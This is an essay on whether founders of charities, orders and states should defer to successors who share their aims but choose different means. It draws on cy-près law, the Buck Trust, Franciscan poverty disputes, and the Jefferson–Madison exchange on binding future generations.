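# Whether a founder should defer to successors who pursue shared aims by different means

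## What the question asks

People who found hospitals, schools, religious orders or states usually want the project to outlive them, so they have to decide how far later people may depart from the plan. Lawyers discuss this problem as one of donor intent, the purpose a donor stated for a gift or showed by conduct. Philosophers address it less directly in the ethics of deference. This report is about successors who still want what the founder wanted but think they know a better way to get it. Many other disputes involve successors who no longer care about the founder's aims.

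Suppose that in 1810 a wool merchant leaves her fortune to a board of trustees. Her deed says that she wants to reduce illness in her town, and that the trustees must build and run a fever hospital, which nurses people with infectious diseases and keeps them apart from their neighbours. The plan is sensible for 1810, when many physicians blame fevers on foul air. The hospital opens and runs for a century. By 1910, the town's figures show that vaccination has reduced smallpox, and that most of the hospital's patients have typhoid and live in a few streets with bad wells. The trustees want to close the hospital and spend the endowment on piping clean water into those streets, because the fund can't pay for both. They are diligent and honest, and they have read the deed, but they think the merchant chose the wrong remedy. They may be mistaken. The engineer's estimate could be too low, and if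 the hospital closes, anyone who catches scarlet fever in 1911 will have no ward to go to.

The merchant is the founder, the person or group that sets up a project and states what it is for. Her successors are the trustees of 1910 and anyone else who later controls the project and decides how to carry it on. Her aim, the thing she wants the project to achieve and values for itself within the project, is less illness in the town. The hospital is a means, since she values it only because she expects it to work. This is an assumption, and real founders rarely separate aims from means so clearly. A merchant who cared about nursing the sick for its own sake would have a different aim, and the next section gives tests for telling such aims apart.

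Discretion is the range of choices that her instructions leave open. Her deed lets the trustees decide how many nurses to hire and where to put the beds, but it gives them no discretion over pipes. A clause allowing "any other means of lessening sickness that the trustees judge better" would have given them that too.

Horwitz, in *Three Facts of Deference*, a study of American constitutional law, defines deference as a decision-maker's substitution of someone else's judgement for its own. For this question the definition must also include disagreement, so deference here means letting another's judgement settle a question that one would have settled differently. If the trustees showed the merchant a map of the typhoid cases and she came to see the pattern for herself, she would change her mind and have nothing left to defer about. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry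 of Deference*, makes the same distinction for beliefs. Advice may prompt a belief, but the believer defers only if the belief continues to depend on the other person's word.

### Believing, permitting, empowering

A founder might defer to her successors by believing that they are right. Howell distinguishes this from deference in action, as when a man who distrusts his own taste wears whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming any view about whether it looks best. Deferring in belief requires more, but it can still be reasonable. Buchak argues in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* that a person can rationally defer to an authority even when the authority's pronouncement goes against that person's own reasoning.

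It also matters what the belief is about. The merchant might take the trustees' word on a fact, such as that typhoid travels in water. She might rely on them to apply her own values, such as by weighing the people who are ill this winter against a larger number who would otherwise fall ill over the next ten years. Howell compares this to consulting a priest who shares one's values and helps work out what they imply. Or she might adopt a new value on their say-so, such as that a concert hall matters more than the town's health. Howell sees little wrong with relying on others for facts, something troubling in relying on them to apply one's values, and the most trouble in adopting a value from them. A founder whose successors share her aim never has to adopt a new value in order to defer to them. The merchant and her trustees disagree mostly about facts concerning wells, and partly about how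 to weigh what they both value.

She could also permit the trustees to act while still thinking them wrong. In *Deferring*, a review of a book by the legal philosopher Philip Soper, Schauer (2005) credits Soper with seeing that people often defer in this way to those with less authority, as a higher court does to a lower court's findings, a teacher to a student, or a parent to a child. Sometimes the motive is strategic, as when parents want a child to learn from a mistake or want a quiet evening. Soper thinks there is also a moral reason. We imagine ourselves in the other person's place, doing their best for a community we both belong to, and out of respect for them and for ourselves we let their decision stand.

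That description fits a founder and loyal trustees rather well, but it is incomplete, and Schauer gives two reasons for caution. First, a practice can be widespread without any moral reason behind it, like his example of selling eggs by the dozen. Second, deference affects people other than the two parties. If the merchant lets a bad plan through out of respect for the board, her deference harms people with typhoid.

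Finally, a founder can give successors the power to act before there is any decision to agree or disagree with. John D. MacArthur, who left his fortune to a foundation, reportedly told one of its trustees, "You fellows will have to figure out how to spend it." The American judge Robert Bork retells the remark in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interpreting the Founder's Vision* (1993). He thinks there may be a case for not letting donors hand such large and uncontrolled power to people they may never have met, for uses they cannot foresee. He suggests that the law might require reasonably specific intentions before it grants a tax exemption. This worry is stronger when a gift has no stated purpose than when the founder fixes the aim and leaves only the means open, since anyone can then ask whether the trustees' spending serves that aim.

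A founder can do any one of these without the others. The merchant might believe that this board is right about water and still refuse to let boards rewrite the plan, because she fears what the next board would do with the precedent. Or she might grant a broad power in 1810 without having any opinion about water.

### Where the founder stands in time

A founder who defers by granting power does so while still writing the terms, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Benjamin Franklin's *Codicil to his Will* (1789) is an unusually clear example. He gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, and for the first hundred years he allowed the managers very little discretion. They had to lend the money at 5 per cent to married tradesmen under twenty-five who had served an apprenticeship in the town. No loan could exceed £60, and each borrower needed two respectable citizens as sureties and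 had to repay a tenth of the principal every year. Franklin estimated that each fund would reach £131,000 by the end of the century. The managers could then spend £100,000 of it on whatever public works they judged most useful, such as bridges, aqueducts or baths. The remaining £31,000 would be lent for another hundred years and grow, he calculated, to £4,061,000. He left that sum to the townspeople and the state governments without instructions, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

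The further ahead Franklin looked, the less he ordered. He fixed the interest rate by command, but in the same document he only recommended that Philadelphia pipe in water from Wissahickon Creek after the first hundred years, if it had not already done so. His reason was that buildings and paving carry off the rain that would otherwise renew the springs, so the wells of old cities go bad.

The money survived, though not in the amounts Franklin had predicted. Education Week (1990) reported that after two hundred years the Boston fund stood at about $4.5 million and the Philadelphia fund, under the same directions, at about $520,000. Franklin had declined to say what he wanted, and Philadelphia's mayor, touchingly, appointed a committee of Franklin scholars, the people most likely to know, to advise on spending the city's fund.

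Unlike someone who leaves only a deed, a founder who is alive and watching can ask the trustees for their figures, change her mind, argue or revise the terms. Franklin revoked a gift of £2,000 for making the river Schuylkill navigable, which he had left in his will the year before, when he learned that nobody was likely to start the work for many years. How much a living founder can do depends on how much control she has kept. Bork recalls that Henry Ford II resigned as a trustee of the Ford Foundation in 1977, complaining in his letter that the foundation was a creature of capitalism and that he could hardly find any recognition of this in its work. Ford was the founding family's heir, not the founder, but a founder who has signed away all control is in much the same position. She can protest or leave, but whether she defers makes little difference to what the board does.

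Writing a deed also calls for different reasoning from watching successors act under it, even for the same person. Schauer imagines a legislator who expects appeal judges to defer heavily to trial judges, but believes that trial judges, who have more cases and less experience, decide worse on average. Each act of deference may be admirable, yet litigants end up worse off. The legislator therefore has a reason to limit deference that no single judge has. The merchant writing her deed in 1810 is in the legislator's position because she has to consider every board for a century, including the foolish ones. If she could be present in 1910, she would have only one board and one plan to judge. She might write a narrow deed in 1810 and approve the pipes in 1910 without contradicting herself.

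The dead founder can do none of this. Others act on her recorded wishes, and they will disagree about what the record supports. Bork discusses the trust of a Mrs. Buck, who had repeatedly directed that her money go to Marin County in California. After her death the fund grew enormously, and some people proposed spending part of it elsewhere around San Francisco, arguing that she would have agreed had she known how much she was giving. Bork calls this pure speculation. He says courts rightly extend a general principle to new circumstances, as when they applied the freedom of the press to radio and television. But they would not rewrite the rule that a President must be at least thirty-five because people now mature at a different age, and he thinks the Marin County limit should be treated like the age rule.

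This test is hard to apply to the fever hospital because the merchant seems to have written down both a principle ("reduce illness") and a specific requirement ("a fever hospital"). Under Bork's reasoning, the trustees would probably be held to the hospital. But the Marin limit settled who would benefit from the money, which is at least arguably part of the aim, whereas the hospital is, by stipulation, only a way of helping people whom the pipes would also help.

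Mrs. Buck did not defer to anyone in the dispute over her money, whoever was right about it. A dead founder can defer only through what she wrote while alive. If the merchant put a clause about other means into her deed, she deferred in 1810, a hundred years before anyone made the judgement she was deferring to. If she put in no such clause and the trustees lay pipes anyway, the decision rests on their view, or a court's, of what she would have wanted. Under the doctrine of cy-près, a judge can redirect a charitable gift to a purpose near the original when the original fails. The redirection may be good, but the court makes that decision, and calling it the merchant's deference implies a consent she never gave. Asking whether a dead founder should defer therefore means asking what she should have written.

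### Some questions that resemble this one

Obedience is the easiest to confuse with deference, because discussions of authority use the two words almost interchangeably. Moore and Beatty (2012) describe the usual contrast in political theory: a political authority issues commands for people to obey, and a scientific authority issues statements for people to believe. On the influential theory of Joseph Raz, which Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, sets out to revise, a legitimate authority gives its subjects "exclusionary" reasons, that is, reasons to set aside some of their own reasons and do as they are told. The trustees have no such standing over the merchant. They hold her money on her terms. At most they are authorities about drains, in the way a doctor is an authority about fevers, and if she defers to them she does so from above. (Whether they must obey her is a separate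 matter, which turns on a founder's right to bind later people.)

Compromise is also different from deference. Suppose the trustees of 1910 wanted to spend the fund on a racecourse. The merchant, if alive, might bargain with them and end up with half a hospital and half a racecourse, each side giving up something it wanted. When both sides want the least illness for the money, they have no competing aims to trade, and splitting the fund could be the worst choice by either side's standard, since half a water main delivers no water. Bork's complaint against the Ford Foundation, at least as he tells it, resembles the racecourse case, because he thinks its officers had replaced the donors' principles with their own.

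The merchant has to decide how much to leave to her trustees' judgement, however they came to hold the post. Whom to appoint is a separate question. Franklin answered it by naming offices instead of individuals, putting Boston's fund under the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Choosing well helps, but a founder may get to choose only the first board. Bork points out that foundation officials may pick their own successors, so by 1910 the merchant's trustees could be several such choices away from anyone she knew.

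What the merchant should decide depends first on whether the trustees really want less illness in the town, or want something that merely sounds like it. It also depends on who is more likely to be right about the remedy, and the board has a century of case records that she could not have had. The board's abilities matter too, because a board that can rebuild a town's water supply can prevent far more illness than one that can only run wards, but can also make a much more expensive mistake. Finally, it depends on what she values. The evidence about wells can decide the matter if she would be content with a healthy town that had forgotten her hospital, but not if she also wanted the wards to go on existing.

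## When successors share a founder's aims

The trustees of 1910 claim to want what the merchant wanted. If she wanted to treat fever patients, the claim is false, because a water main doesn't treat patients. If she wanted to reduce illness in the town, they share her aim and have changed only the means. If she wanted to improve the townspeople's lives, even a board that closed the hospital to build a concert hall would share her aim, provided it sincerely believed that music would do people more good. All three descriptions are true of her, because she wanted to treat fever patients in order to reduce illness, and to reduce illness so that people would live better.

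This is the generality problem. People who want a change can describe the founder's purpose broadly, and opponents can describe it narrowly, without either side saying anything false. When the description is broad enough, disagreement about aims almost disappears. Bork recalls in his Philanthropy Roundtable essay that John D. Rockefeller wanted his money to promote the "well-being of mankind throughout the world", an aim that almost any honest trustee would share.

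Magallanes's *Beyond Donor Intent* describes how Panthea Hopkins left her house to her church in 1899 as a home for its pastor. The church later wanted to sell the house, pay its pastor a housing allowance instead, as many churches now do, and put the proceeds into its general account. One could describe Hopkins's aim as having the pastor live in that house, housing the pastor, or supporting her church. The court chose the second description. It allowed the sale but made the church keep the proceeds in a separate fund for the pastor's housing, a restriction Magallanes thinks needlessly narrow. The judges believed they were following what Hopkins had clearly expressed, but her words, that the house be "used for and occupied as a parsonage", fit the first description at least as well.

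The alternatives a founder had help show what she was aiming at. The merchant could have endowed a school or a concert hall in 1810, but she gave this fund to the fight against illness. She may have cared about learning and music too, but "improving lives" is too broad a description of the project, even if it is true of her. Her choice does much less to rule out the narrow description. Nobody offered her a water main, and she had never considered one, so her choice of a hospital is no evidence of which she would have preferred.

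### Three tests

The simplest test of shared aims, whether successors can state their purpose in the founder's own words, can accept the wrong successors and reject the right ones. It is easy to apply, and a founder who distrusts clever trustees may like it for that reason. But a board could pass it by buying cottages in the next parish and moving the town's residents with tuberculosis into them. The town would then have less illness, as the deed requires, but nobody would be healthier. The test can also reject a board that shares the founder's aim but describes it differently. Physicians in 1810 used "fever" for many diseases that later physicians named separately, so a board that resolved in 1910 to fight "enteric infection" could be doing what the merchant meant.

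The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a concept, such as fairness, from conceptions of it, which are different views of what it requires. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly has some examples in mind, but he has asked them to be fair, not to copy his examples. If a grown daughter persuades him that one of the examples was unfair, he can say that she has followed his instruction rather than changed it. On this test, successors share a founder's aim if they pursue the same concept, even under a different conception.

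But sometimes the founder meant the conception. Suppose a Baptist builds a chapel "for the practice of true religion". A century later, her trustees sincerely come to believe that Roman Catholicism is the true religion and bring in a priest. They have kept her concept but adopted a rival conception of it, and she would say that they had taken her chapel. The test also helps little with the fever hospital, because the merchant and her trustees agree about what illness is but disagree about what causes it.

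A third test is whether the founder would have approved if she had known what her successors know. This explains why laying the pipes seems loyal to the merchant, who would probably have agreed to it if she had seen the map of typhoid cases. But a founder can approve of a plan that has nothing to do with her original aim. If by 1910 the town were rich and healthy and a famine had broken out two counties away, a kind merchant who knew this might have wanted the whole endowment to go to the starving. Trustees who sent it there might be acting well, but they would not be reducing illness in her town by other means. A founder can also reject a plan that serves her aim. If the merchant had quarrelled with the owner of the waterworks, she might have refused to enrich his heirs whatever the map showed, even though the pipes would still have reduced illness in her town.

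It is also hard to know what the founder would have answered. Tait, in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*, quotes the trusts scholar Austin Scott, who observed that donors rarely think about their plans failing. A court therefore has to guess "not as to what he intended but as to what he would have intended". It is unclear, too, how much the imaginary founder should be told. A merchant from 1810 who learned only the typhoid figures would still hold the views of her time about who deserves help. If she learned everything the trustees know, she would probably adopt much of their outlook too, and her approval would then be little more than the trustees' approval of themselves.

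It may be more useful to ask whether the founder and her successors would count the same things as failure. If the pipes go in and there is as much typhoid five years later, trustees who share the merchant's aim will be dismayed and look for another remedy, perhaps even reopening the wards, while trustees who wanted pipes because a modern town ought to have them will be satisfied. The board that moved its consumptives to the next parish would also show that it didn't share her aim, since it would be content with a result she would have thought worthless. This doesn't remove the generality problem, because someone still has to say what she would have counted as failure, but a founder can write that down more easily than she can list the remedies of the next century.

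### When the means is part of the aim

A climber who took a helicopter to the summit would not get what she wanted, because the climb was part of her aim. Similarly, if the merchant wanted the sick of her town to have someone sitting beside them at night, the wards were part of her aim, and replacing them with pipes would abandon her project, however many cases of typhoid the pipes prevented.

Two thought experiments help to tell such aims apart. In the first, the town has no fever and no hospital, so the founder gets the result without the means. Would she feel that she had got everything she wanted? In the second, the hospital has its nurses, but they make no difference to how many patients recover or how many people catch the disease. Would she still want them? A merchant who cares only about reducing illness would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A religious order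 that nurses the sick as a work of mercy might give the opposite answers. Many real founders would say "partly" to both, in which case changing the means loses something even when it is the right decision.

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 works to Fisk University, a historically black university in Nashville, on condition that Fisk show them as one collection and never sell them. Most came from the collection of her late husband, Alfred Stieglitz. By 2005 Fisk was short of money. It later proposed to sell a half share to the Crystal Bridges Museum in Arkansas for $30 million, with each institution showing the works for half of each year. If O'Keeffe mainly wanted people in the South to see modern art, a rich museum could serve that aim well. But Magallanes reports that she chose Fisk to encourage integration, by giving black and white visitors a place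 to meet and talk about art in a segregated city. If so, showing the works at Fisk was part of her aim. The trial court found that O'Keeffe had a specific purpose and refused Fisk's request. The appeal court, on the same record, held that her motive was to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South. As Tait recounts, the trial court then approved the sale, partly because Fisk and the museum had agreed to keep the collection's presence in Nashville.

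### Francis's Testament

Francis of Assisi founded the Order of Friars Minor, the Franciscans, under a Rule that forbade them to own anything or accept money. Shortly before his death in 1226, he dictated *The Testament*, in which he commanded the friars "not to place any gloss upon the Rule". He also forbade them to ask the papal court for letters of protection, or to accept churches and dwellings that did not fit the poverty they had promised. They were to read the document aloud with the Rule at every chapter, the friars' governing assembly. In the same text he promised to obey the general minister, the head of the order, as his master, even though he was also giving the minister orders.

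The order was growing quickly, and it found the Testament embarrassing, according to the introduction to David Burr's translation, *The Testament of St. Francis*. The friars could hardly preach without papal protection, or explain the Rule to many recruits unless theologians could settle what it meant. In 1230 their leaders asked Pope Gregory IX whether the Testament bound them.

In *Quo elongati*, Gregory IX claimed to know Francis's intentions well because he had been his friend and had stood by him while he composed the Rule. But he based his ruling on Francis's lack of authority. The Testament did not bind the friars, he held, because Francis had issued it without their consent, above all that of the ministers, and because he could not bind his successor, since equals have no power over each other. Gregory then explained how to read the Rule, although Francis had forbidden this. The friars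 could not accept money, but someone else could hold it and pay for what they needed. Gregory treated this person as the agent of the donor or the seller, even when the friars had chosen him. The friars could own nothing, singly or together, but they could use books and furniture. They kept every word of the Rule about money while their friends looked after funds for them, which shows the weakness of the same-words test in practice.

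Half a century later, Pope Nicholas III argued more directly from what Francis would have wanted. One line of the Rule made only the ministers and their deputies, the custodians, responsible for looking after the sick and seeing to the friars' clothing. In his decree of 1279, translated into English by Kilcullen and Scott (1996) in *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty*, Nicholas pointed out that there were few friars when Francis wrote this. He thought it unlikely that Francis had meant to impose an impossible burden or to leave friars without what they needed, so he allowed the ministers and custodians to delegate. The third test works well here because the line's purpose is fairly obvious.

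Nicholas declared that the Rule did not require manual labour of friars who were busy with study or worship. This exemption arguably preserved most of Francis's purpose in asking for such work, though it seems at first to contradict him. Francis had written in the Testament that he earnestly desired all the brothers to do honest work, and that those who did not know how should learn. His reasons were to set an example and to avoid idleness, and a friar who spends his days studying isn't idle.

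Francis gave no such reason for poverty. He wrote that God had shown him he should live "according to the pattern of the Holy Gospel", and that the first brothers gave away what they had, kept one patched tunic each, and "desired nothing more". He also told friars to flee to another country and do penance there if people would not receive them, even though a papal letter might have let them stay and preach. This instruction concerns privilege rather than property, but it suggests that he valued the friars' way of life apart from its results, since he was prepared to lose an audience to preserve it.

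Others in the thirteenth century saw poverty as a tool. The Dominican Thomas Aquinas argued in his *Summa* (online at CCEL) that perfection consists in following Christ and that poverty is "like an instrument or exercise" for attaining it. Nicholas, by contrast, called the renunciation of all ownership for God's sake meritorious and holy. He distinguished ownership and legal rights to use a thing from simple use, meaning the act of using it, such as eating bread. The friars could give up everything except simple use, and the Roman Church would own most of what they used.

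This left it unclear whether a friar who owned nothing but dined well was living in poverty. Nicholas told the friars to use only what they needed, but they disagreed about whether their vow required it. Pope Clement V set out the two positions in a 1312 decree, reproduced in the Fraternity of the Holy Cross' *In what manner the Friars Minor must use things*. Some friars held that the vow obliged them to use things as sparingly as possible. Others held that they had promised to give up ownership, but not to endure any particular degree of hardship. The stricter party, the Spirituals, led by the theologian Peter John Olivi, saw living poorly as the order's purpose. Their opponents could in effect treat a friar's comfort as a means, and adjust it to whatever study and preaching required.

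Pope John XXII ended the argument by force. According to the encyclopedia article *John XXII, Pope*, the inquisition received twenty-five Spirituals and burned four. In 1322 John condemned the whole order's doctrine of poverty, and he soon made it heresy to say that Christ and his apostles had owned nothing.

Both parties of friars had promised to keep the same Rule, and both professed poverty but understood it differently, so neither the words nor the concept could settle which of them shared Francis's aim. The evidence on the third test suggests that the Spirituals understood his aim better, at least as regards poverty. The relaxed party could point out that Francis wrote the Rule for a smaller order, but he dictated the Testament when the order was already growing fast and he was anxious about its future. He already had much of the information his successors relied on, and he responded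 by insisting on the plan. This doesn't show that the friars had to follow his aim, or that they would have done more good if they had.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, whose trust Bork compared to the age rule for Presidents, died in 1975. Her will left oil shares worth about $10 million in trust for "care for the needy" in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and Tait reports that the trust was worth more than $400 million when the dispute over it came to trial. Marin had one of the highest incomes per person in the United States and relatively few charitable needs.

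In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to let it spend an unspecified part of the money in the four other Bay Area counties it served. It argued that Buck could not have anticipated the change in the size of her gift, and that spending all of it in Marin was inefficient because the same money would do more good elsewhere. Its opponents replied that there was no surprise of the kind the law recognises, and that Buck had meant to limit her gift to Marin whatever it was worth. They blamed any inefficiency on the foundation's own conflicts of interest and poor administration. John Simon, a law professor whom Tait quotes, recalled that critics called the petition "an offense against capitalism, the American way of life, and God".

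The argument from efficiency assumes, without any support from the will, that Buck's aim was to help needy people and that she chose Marin only because she expected the money to help them there. People usually leave money to their own county because they live there, not because they have compared it with others and found it the most cost-effective place to give. If helping Marin was part of her aim, spending the money in Oakland would do more good but pursue a different aim, and the foundation could not claim to be carrying out her plan by better means.

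The argument from surprise is more interesting, because it applies even if Buck did want to help Marin. Suppose I hand a friend my wallet and ask him to spend what's in it on lunch for the children. If he finds £2,000 instead of the £20 I thought was there, he'd be wrong to spend it all on sandwiches, even though I meant the money for lunch. Buck may have wanted to help Marin substantially, and then help other people once Marin had enough. But she may equally have wanted Marin to have all of it. Donors knowingly give to rich universities every year, so the recipients' wealth is poor evidence of a mistake.

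After a six-month trial, the court refused the petition on 15 August 1986. It held that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability," and found that the trustees could still spend the income as the will directed. The following year it ordered money for three large projects: a centre on ageing, an institute on alcohol and other drug problems, and an educational institute. The spending stayed inside Marin County, but research on ageing could help people far beyond it.

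### What courts will change

The foundation had asked for cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Eason's *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts* sets out how the doctrine traditionally works in American law. The gift must be charitable, and the donor must have meant her restrictions to bind. The court then asks whether her purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, as when a fund pays to treat a disease that no longer exists. If it has, the court asks whether she had a "general charitable intent", meaning that she would rather see the money go to a similar cause than have the gift fail. If she did, the court chooses a new purpose as near as possible to the old one. If she wanted only her exact plan, the gift fails, and the money usually goes to her heirs.

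Under the requirement of general intent, courts decide whether a donor's chosen means were part of the aim. One donor left scholarship money to Amherst College for Protestant, Gentile boys, and Amherst refused it on those terms. A New Jersey court struck out the religious restriction because it thought he had mainly wanted to help his old college. But the Georgia courts reached the opposite conclusion about Senator Augustus Bacon, who had left land in Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people only. After the US Supreme Court ruled out segregation there, they held that segregation was inseparable from his plan. The gift failed, Bacon's heirs took the land, and developers built on it.

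Eason doubts that judges can find such intentions. He notes that even the official reporter of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, called the inquiry "artificial and speculative". He adds that courts have reached opposite results on similar facts. Partly in response to this criticism, the *Restatement* and the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for the states, loosened the doctrine in the early 2000s. Courts now presume a general intent unless there is evidence against it, and the new purpose need only be reasonably close to the old one. After the dispute over Buck's money, reformers also added "wasteful" to the grounds for a change. Tait reports that thirty-one states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Code by 2015, though Eason found that some of the adopting states had kept their older cy-près rules.

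Magallanes goes further, proposing that once a purpose has become impracticable, courts should stop guessing at the donor's wishes and ask what a "reasonable donor" would accept. They would weigh the public benefit, the time since the gift, the administrative burden and the risk of discouraging future donors. Courts would no longer ask whether anyone shared the founder's aim, and their approach would be closer to John Stuart Mill's proposal that later generations revise old endowments.

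Even the loosened cy-près doctrine would not help the merchant's trustees. Her hospital is legal, it has patients, and the trustees can afford to run it. "Wasteful" means that a fund is far larger than its purpose needs, and the drafters said expressly that a better use of the money is not enough. A court could redirect the endowment if somebody else paid for the pipes and the wards emptied, but cy-près would not let the trustees use the endowment to pay for the pipes themselves and get rid of the fever.

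The trustees would do better with a separate doctrine called deviation. The Uniform Trust Code allows a court to change a trust's terms if circumstances the founder did not anticipate mean that the change will further the trust's purposes. Pipes would further the purpose of reducing illness, but not that of nursing fever patients. Tait quotes the legal scholar Alex Johnson's complaint that courts can decide such cases in advance by labelling a change administrative, so that the generous rule applies, or substantive, so that the strict one does. The trustees' case would therefore depend on how the judge described the merchant's purpose. A clause in her deed about other means would have spared them most of that uncertainty.

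## Whether a founder has a right to be obeyed

A founder's authority is a separate matter from her wisdom, though people who argue about old foundations often confuse the two. When Gregory IX ruled that Francis could not bind his successor, he didn't say that Francis was wrong about poverty. A retired surgeon may know better than anyone how a ward should treat a broken leg, but the staff don't have to obey him. A man who hires a gardener and asks for gravel is entitled to get it, even if grass would look nicer.

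The merchant's trustees have so far argued only that she was mistaken about fevers. That isn't enough if she has a right to be obeyed, because a right that lapsed whenever other people thought they knew better would be worth very little. If she has no such right, they don't need to show that she was mistaken.

### The case against binding

The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot wrote the article "Foundation" for the 1757 volume of Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. It appears in English in the anthology *Encyclopedic Liberty*. He hoped to discourage new foundations and end the "superstitious respect" people had for old ones.

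Most of Turgot's points concern founders' wisdom. He argued that founders rarely foresee what their gifts will do. Asylums for repentant women admitted only applicants who could prove that they had led a debauched life. Spain and parts of Italy had the most free relief and also, he thought, the most misery, because charity paid people not to work. (His evidence was travellers' reports, and one would expect more almsgiving where more people are poor.) Even when a plan is good, he argued, the people carrying it out lose the zeal that began it. A visitor entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity while the attendants chat over the groans, and any inspector the founder appoints will grow as idle as they are. Needs also change, and Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared. When the coinage lost value and a hospital's income shrank,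 its managers removed beds but kept paying the chaplains.

Turgot turned to authority only at the end. "Public utility is the supreme law," he wrote, so the government may give an old foundation's funds a new purpose or abolish it. He argued that citizens have rights that exist independently of society, but private bodies have none, since society created them and they should not outlast their usefulness. That may defeat any claim the hospital board makes for itself, but it doesn't defeat the merchant's, because she was a citizen. Her claim depends on whether her rights survived her. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* (2020) identifies public utility as his sole criterion, which may be why he had little to say about what a person may do with her own money. He called founders ignorant and short-sighted, but that is again an objection to their wisdom rather than to their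 right to be obeyed.

His closing image is a better argument. If everyone who ever lived had a tombstone, people would have to knock the stones down and dig up the graves to grow food. This holds even if all the dead were wise and deserved their monuments, because the problem is the number of stones. But it shows only that founders can't all have a permanent claim, so it doesn't apply to a town with one modest fever hospital and plenty of other money.

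A merchant who agreed with Turgot would join a voluntary association rather than endow anything. He admired such associations in Britain and Ireland, and in Bayeux, where residents had pooled money to provide work for beggars who could work and alms for those who couldn't. Subscribers can watch the spending and stop paying when the need ends. The merchant would pay for fever nurses in 1810 and leave the people of 1910 to raise the money for their own pipes, though they might not be able to.

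In "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant attacked a narrower kind of binding, in which an assembly of clergymen swears to an unalterable creed so that it can supervise for ever what its members and the people believe. He called such a contract "absolutely null and void", even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it. He thought that human beings are meant to extend their knowledge and correct their errors, and that one age may not prevent the next from doing so. His test was whether a people could impose the law on itself. It could accept a fixed religious order for a short time while waiting for a better one, provided that people remained free to criticise the order in print, but it could not agree, even for a single lifetime, to a creed that nobody may publicly doubt.

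On this view, a deed that made the trustees swear that foul air causes fever would be void. But the merchant's deed controls money and leaves the trustees free to think and publish what they like about wells. Kant holds that a clergyman must teach the creed of the church he serves, because it employed him on that condition. He may attack the creed in his writings, but he must resign if he decides it contradicts the inner core of religion. By the same reasoning, the trustees should keep the wards open, publish their map of the typhoid cases and ask for permission to change the plan. So a founder who agrees with Kant can still require the trustees to run her hospital, at least for a while, but not to accept her theory of fevers.

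Attaching conditions to an endowment can have much the same effect as forbidding dissent. At Warboys in Huntingdonshire, an endowment continued to fund an annual lecture against witchcraft after people had stopped believing in witches. If founders had endowed every medical post in the country on condition that the holder taught the foul-air theory of disease, they would have kept doubts about it out of medical teaching without a ban.

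Thomas Jefferson went furthest, arguing in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789) that one generation has no right to bind another. He began from a premise he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a thing and take what it produces without owning it outright. He argued that when a man dies, his land reverts to society, and whoever gets it next, whether child or creditor, takes it under society's laws. Since the dead man had no natural right to pass the land on, he also had none to leave his debts attached to it. Otherwise he could consume the produce of several generations in advance, and the land would then belong to the dead.

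Jefferson's next premise was that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so a generation has no right that its members lack as individuals. The law may make an heir pay his father's debts because both live under it. Generations have no such law above them, and he thought they were related to each other as independent nations are.

Jefferson wanted to know how long a generation may bind itself. He first imagined people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then used the naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to model a society with 23,994 births a year. It always has 348,417 people over 21, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year. Half of the adults alive at any time die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Because new adults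 replace those who die, after roughly 19 years the people who had no say in a decision begin to outnumber those who did.

Jefferson held that no debt, law or constitution could rightly last longer than 19 years, and that enforcing one after that was "an act of force and not of right". He applied this to land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. He thought a legislature could authorise such gifts only for its own time, and that whether to compensate the holders afterwards was a question of generosity. He also rejected the reply that later people can always repeal laws they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force long after most people have stopped wanting it. By his reckoning, the merchant's deed of 1810 expired in 1829. Franklin, who wrote his codicil in the same year as Jefferson's letter, tried to direct his managers for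 more than five times as long.

Jefferson's limit on how long a law can bind people is less secure than his arithmetic suggests. Suppose 51 per cent of adults vote for a law. On his figures, deaths would reduce its surviving supporters to less than half of the adult population within about a year. If a law needs the agreement of most living adults, this one would then lapse. Jefferson could answer that the majority spoke for everyone who was an adult at the time of the vote, but that wouldn't explain why the law should bind someone who turned 21 the next day.

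It also matters who gets the power the founder loses. Turgot gave it to the government, Jefferson gave it to the living generation and its legislature, and Kant wanted reformers to put their proposals to the crown. None of them gave it to the people managing the fund. If the merchant's deed had expired in 1829, Parliament could have spent the money on a concert hall, and the trustees would have had no more right than their neighbours to choose pipes. A founder who accepts Jefferson's view can still say what she hopes will happen after nineteen years, but only as advice, which she should address to the public as much as to her board.

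### Madison's reply

Madison answered on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea great and said he would be glad to see the United States proclaim it as a check on unjust or unnecessary burdens, but he didn't think it could hold generally. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing commitments that a legislature can't take back, and ordinary laws, and raised a different objection to applying the idea to each.

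Of Madison's objections, only the one about commitments was a matter of principle. He argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives it only in its natural state. Those who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe a debt for them, which they can discharge only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Some debts even benefit posterity, such as those taken on to fight off a conquest that would have harmed many generations, and nineteen years may be too short to repay them. Madison's condition was that the living should not owe more than they had received, though he added that few of the burdens nations had actually inherited would meet it.

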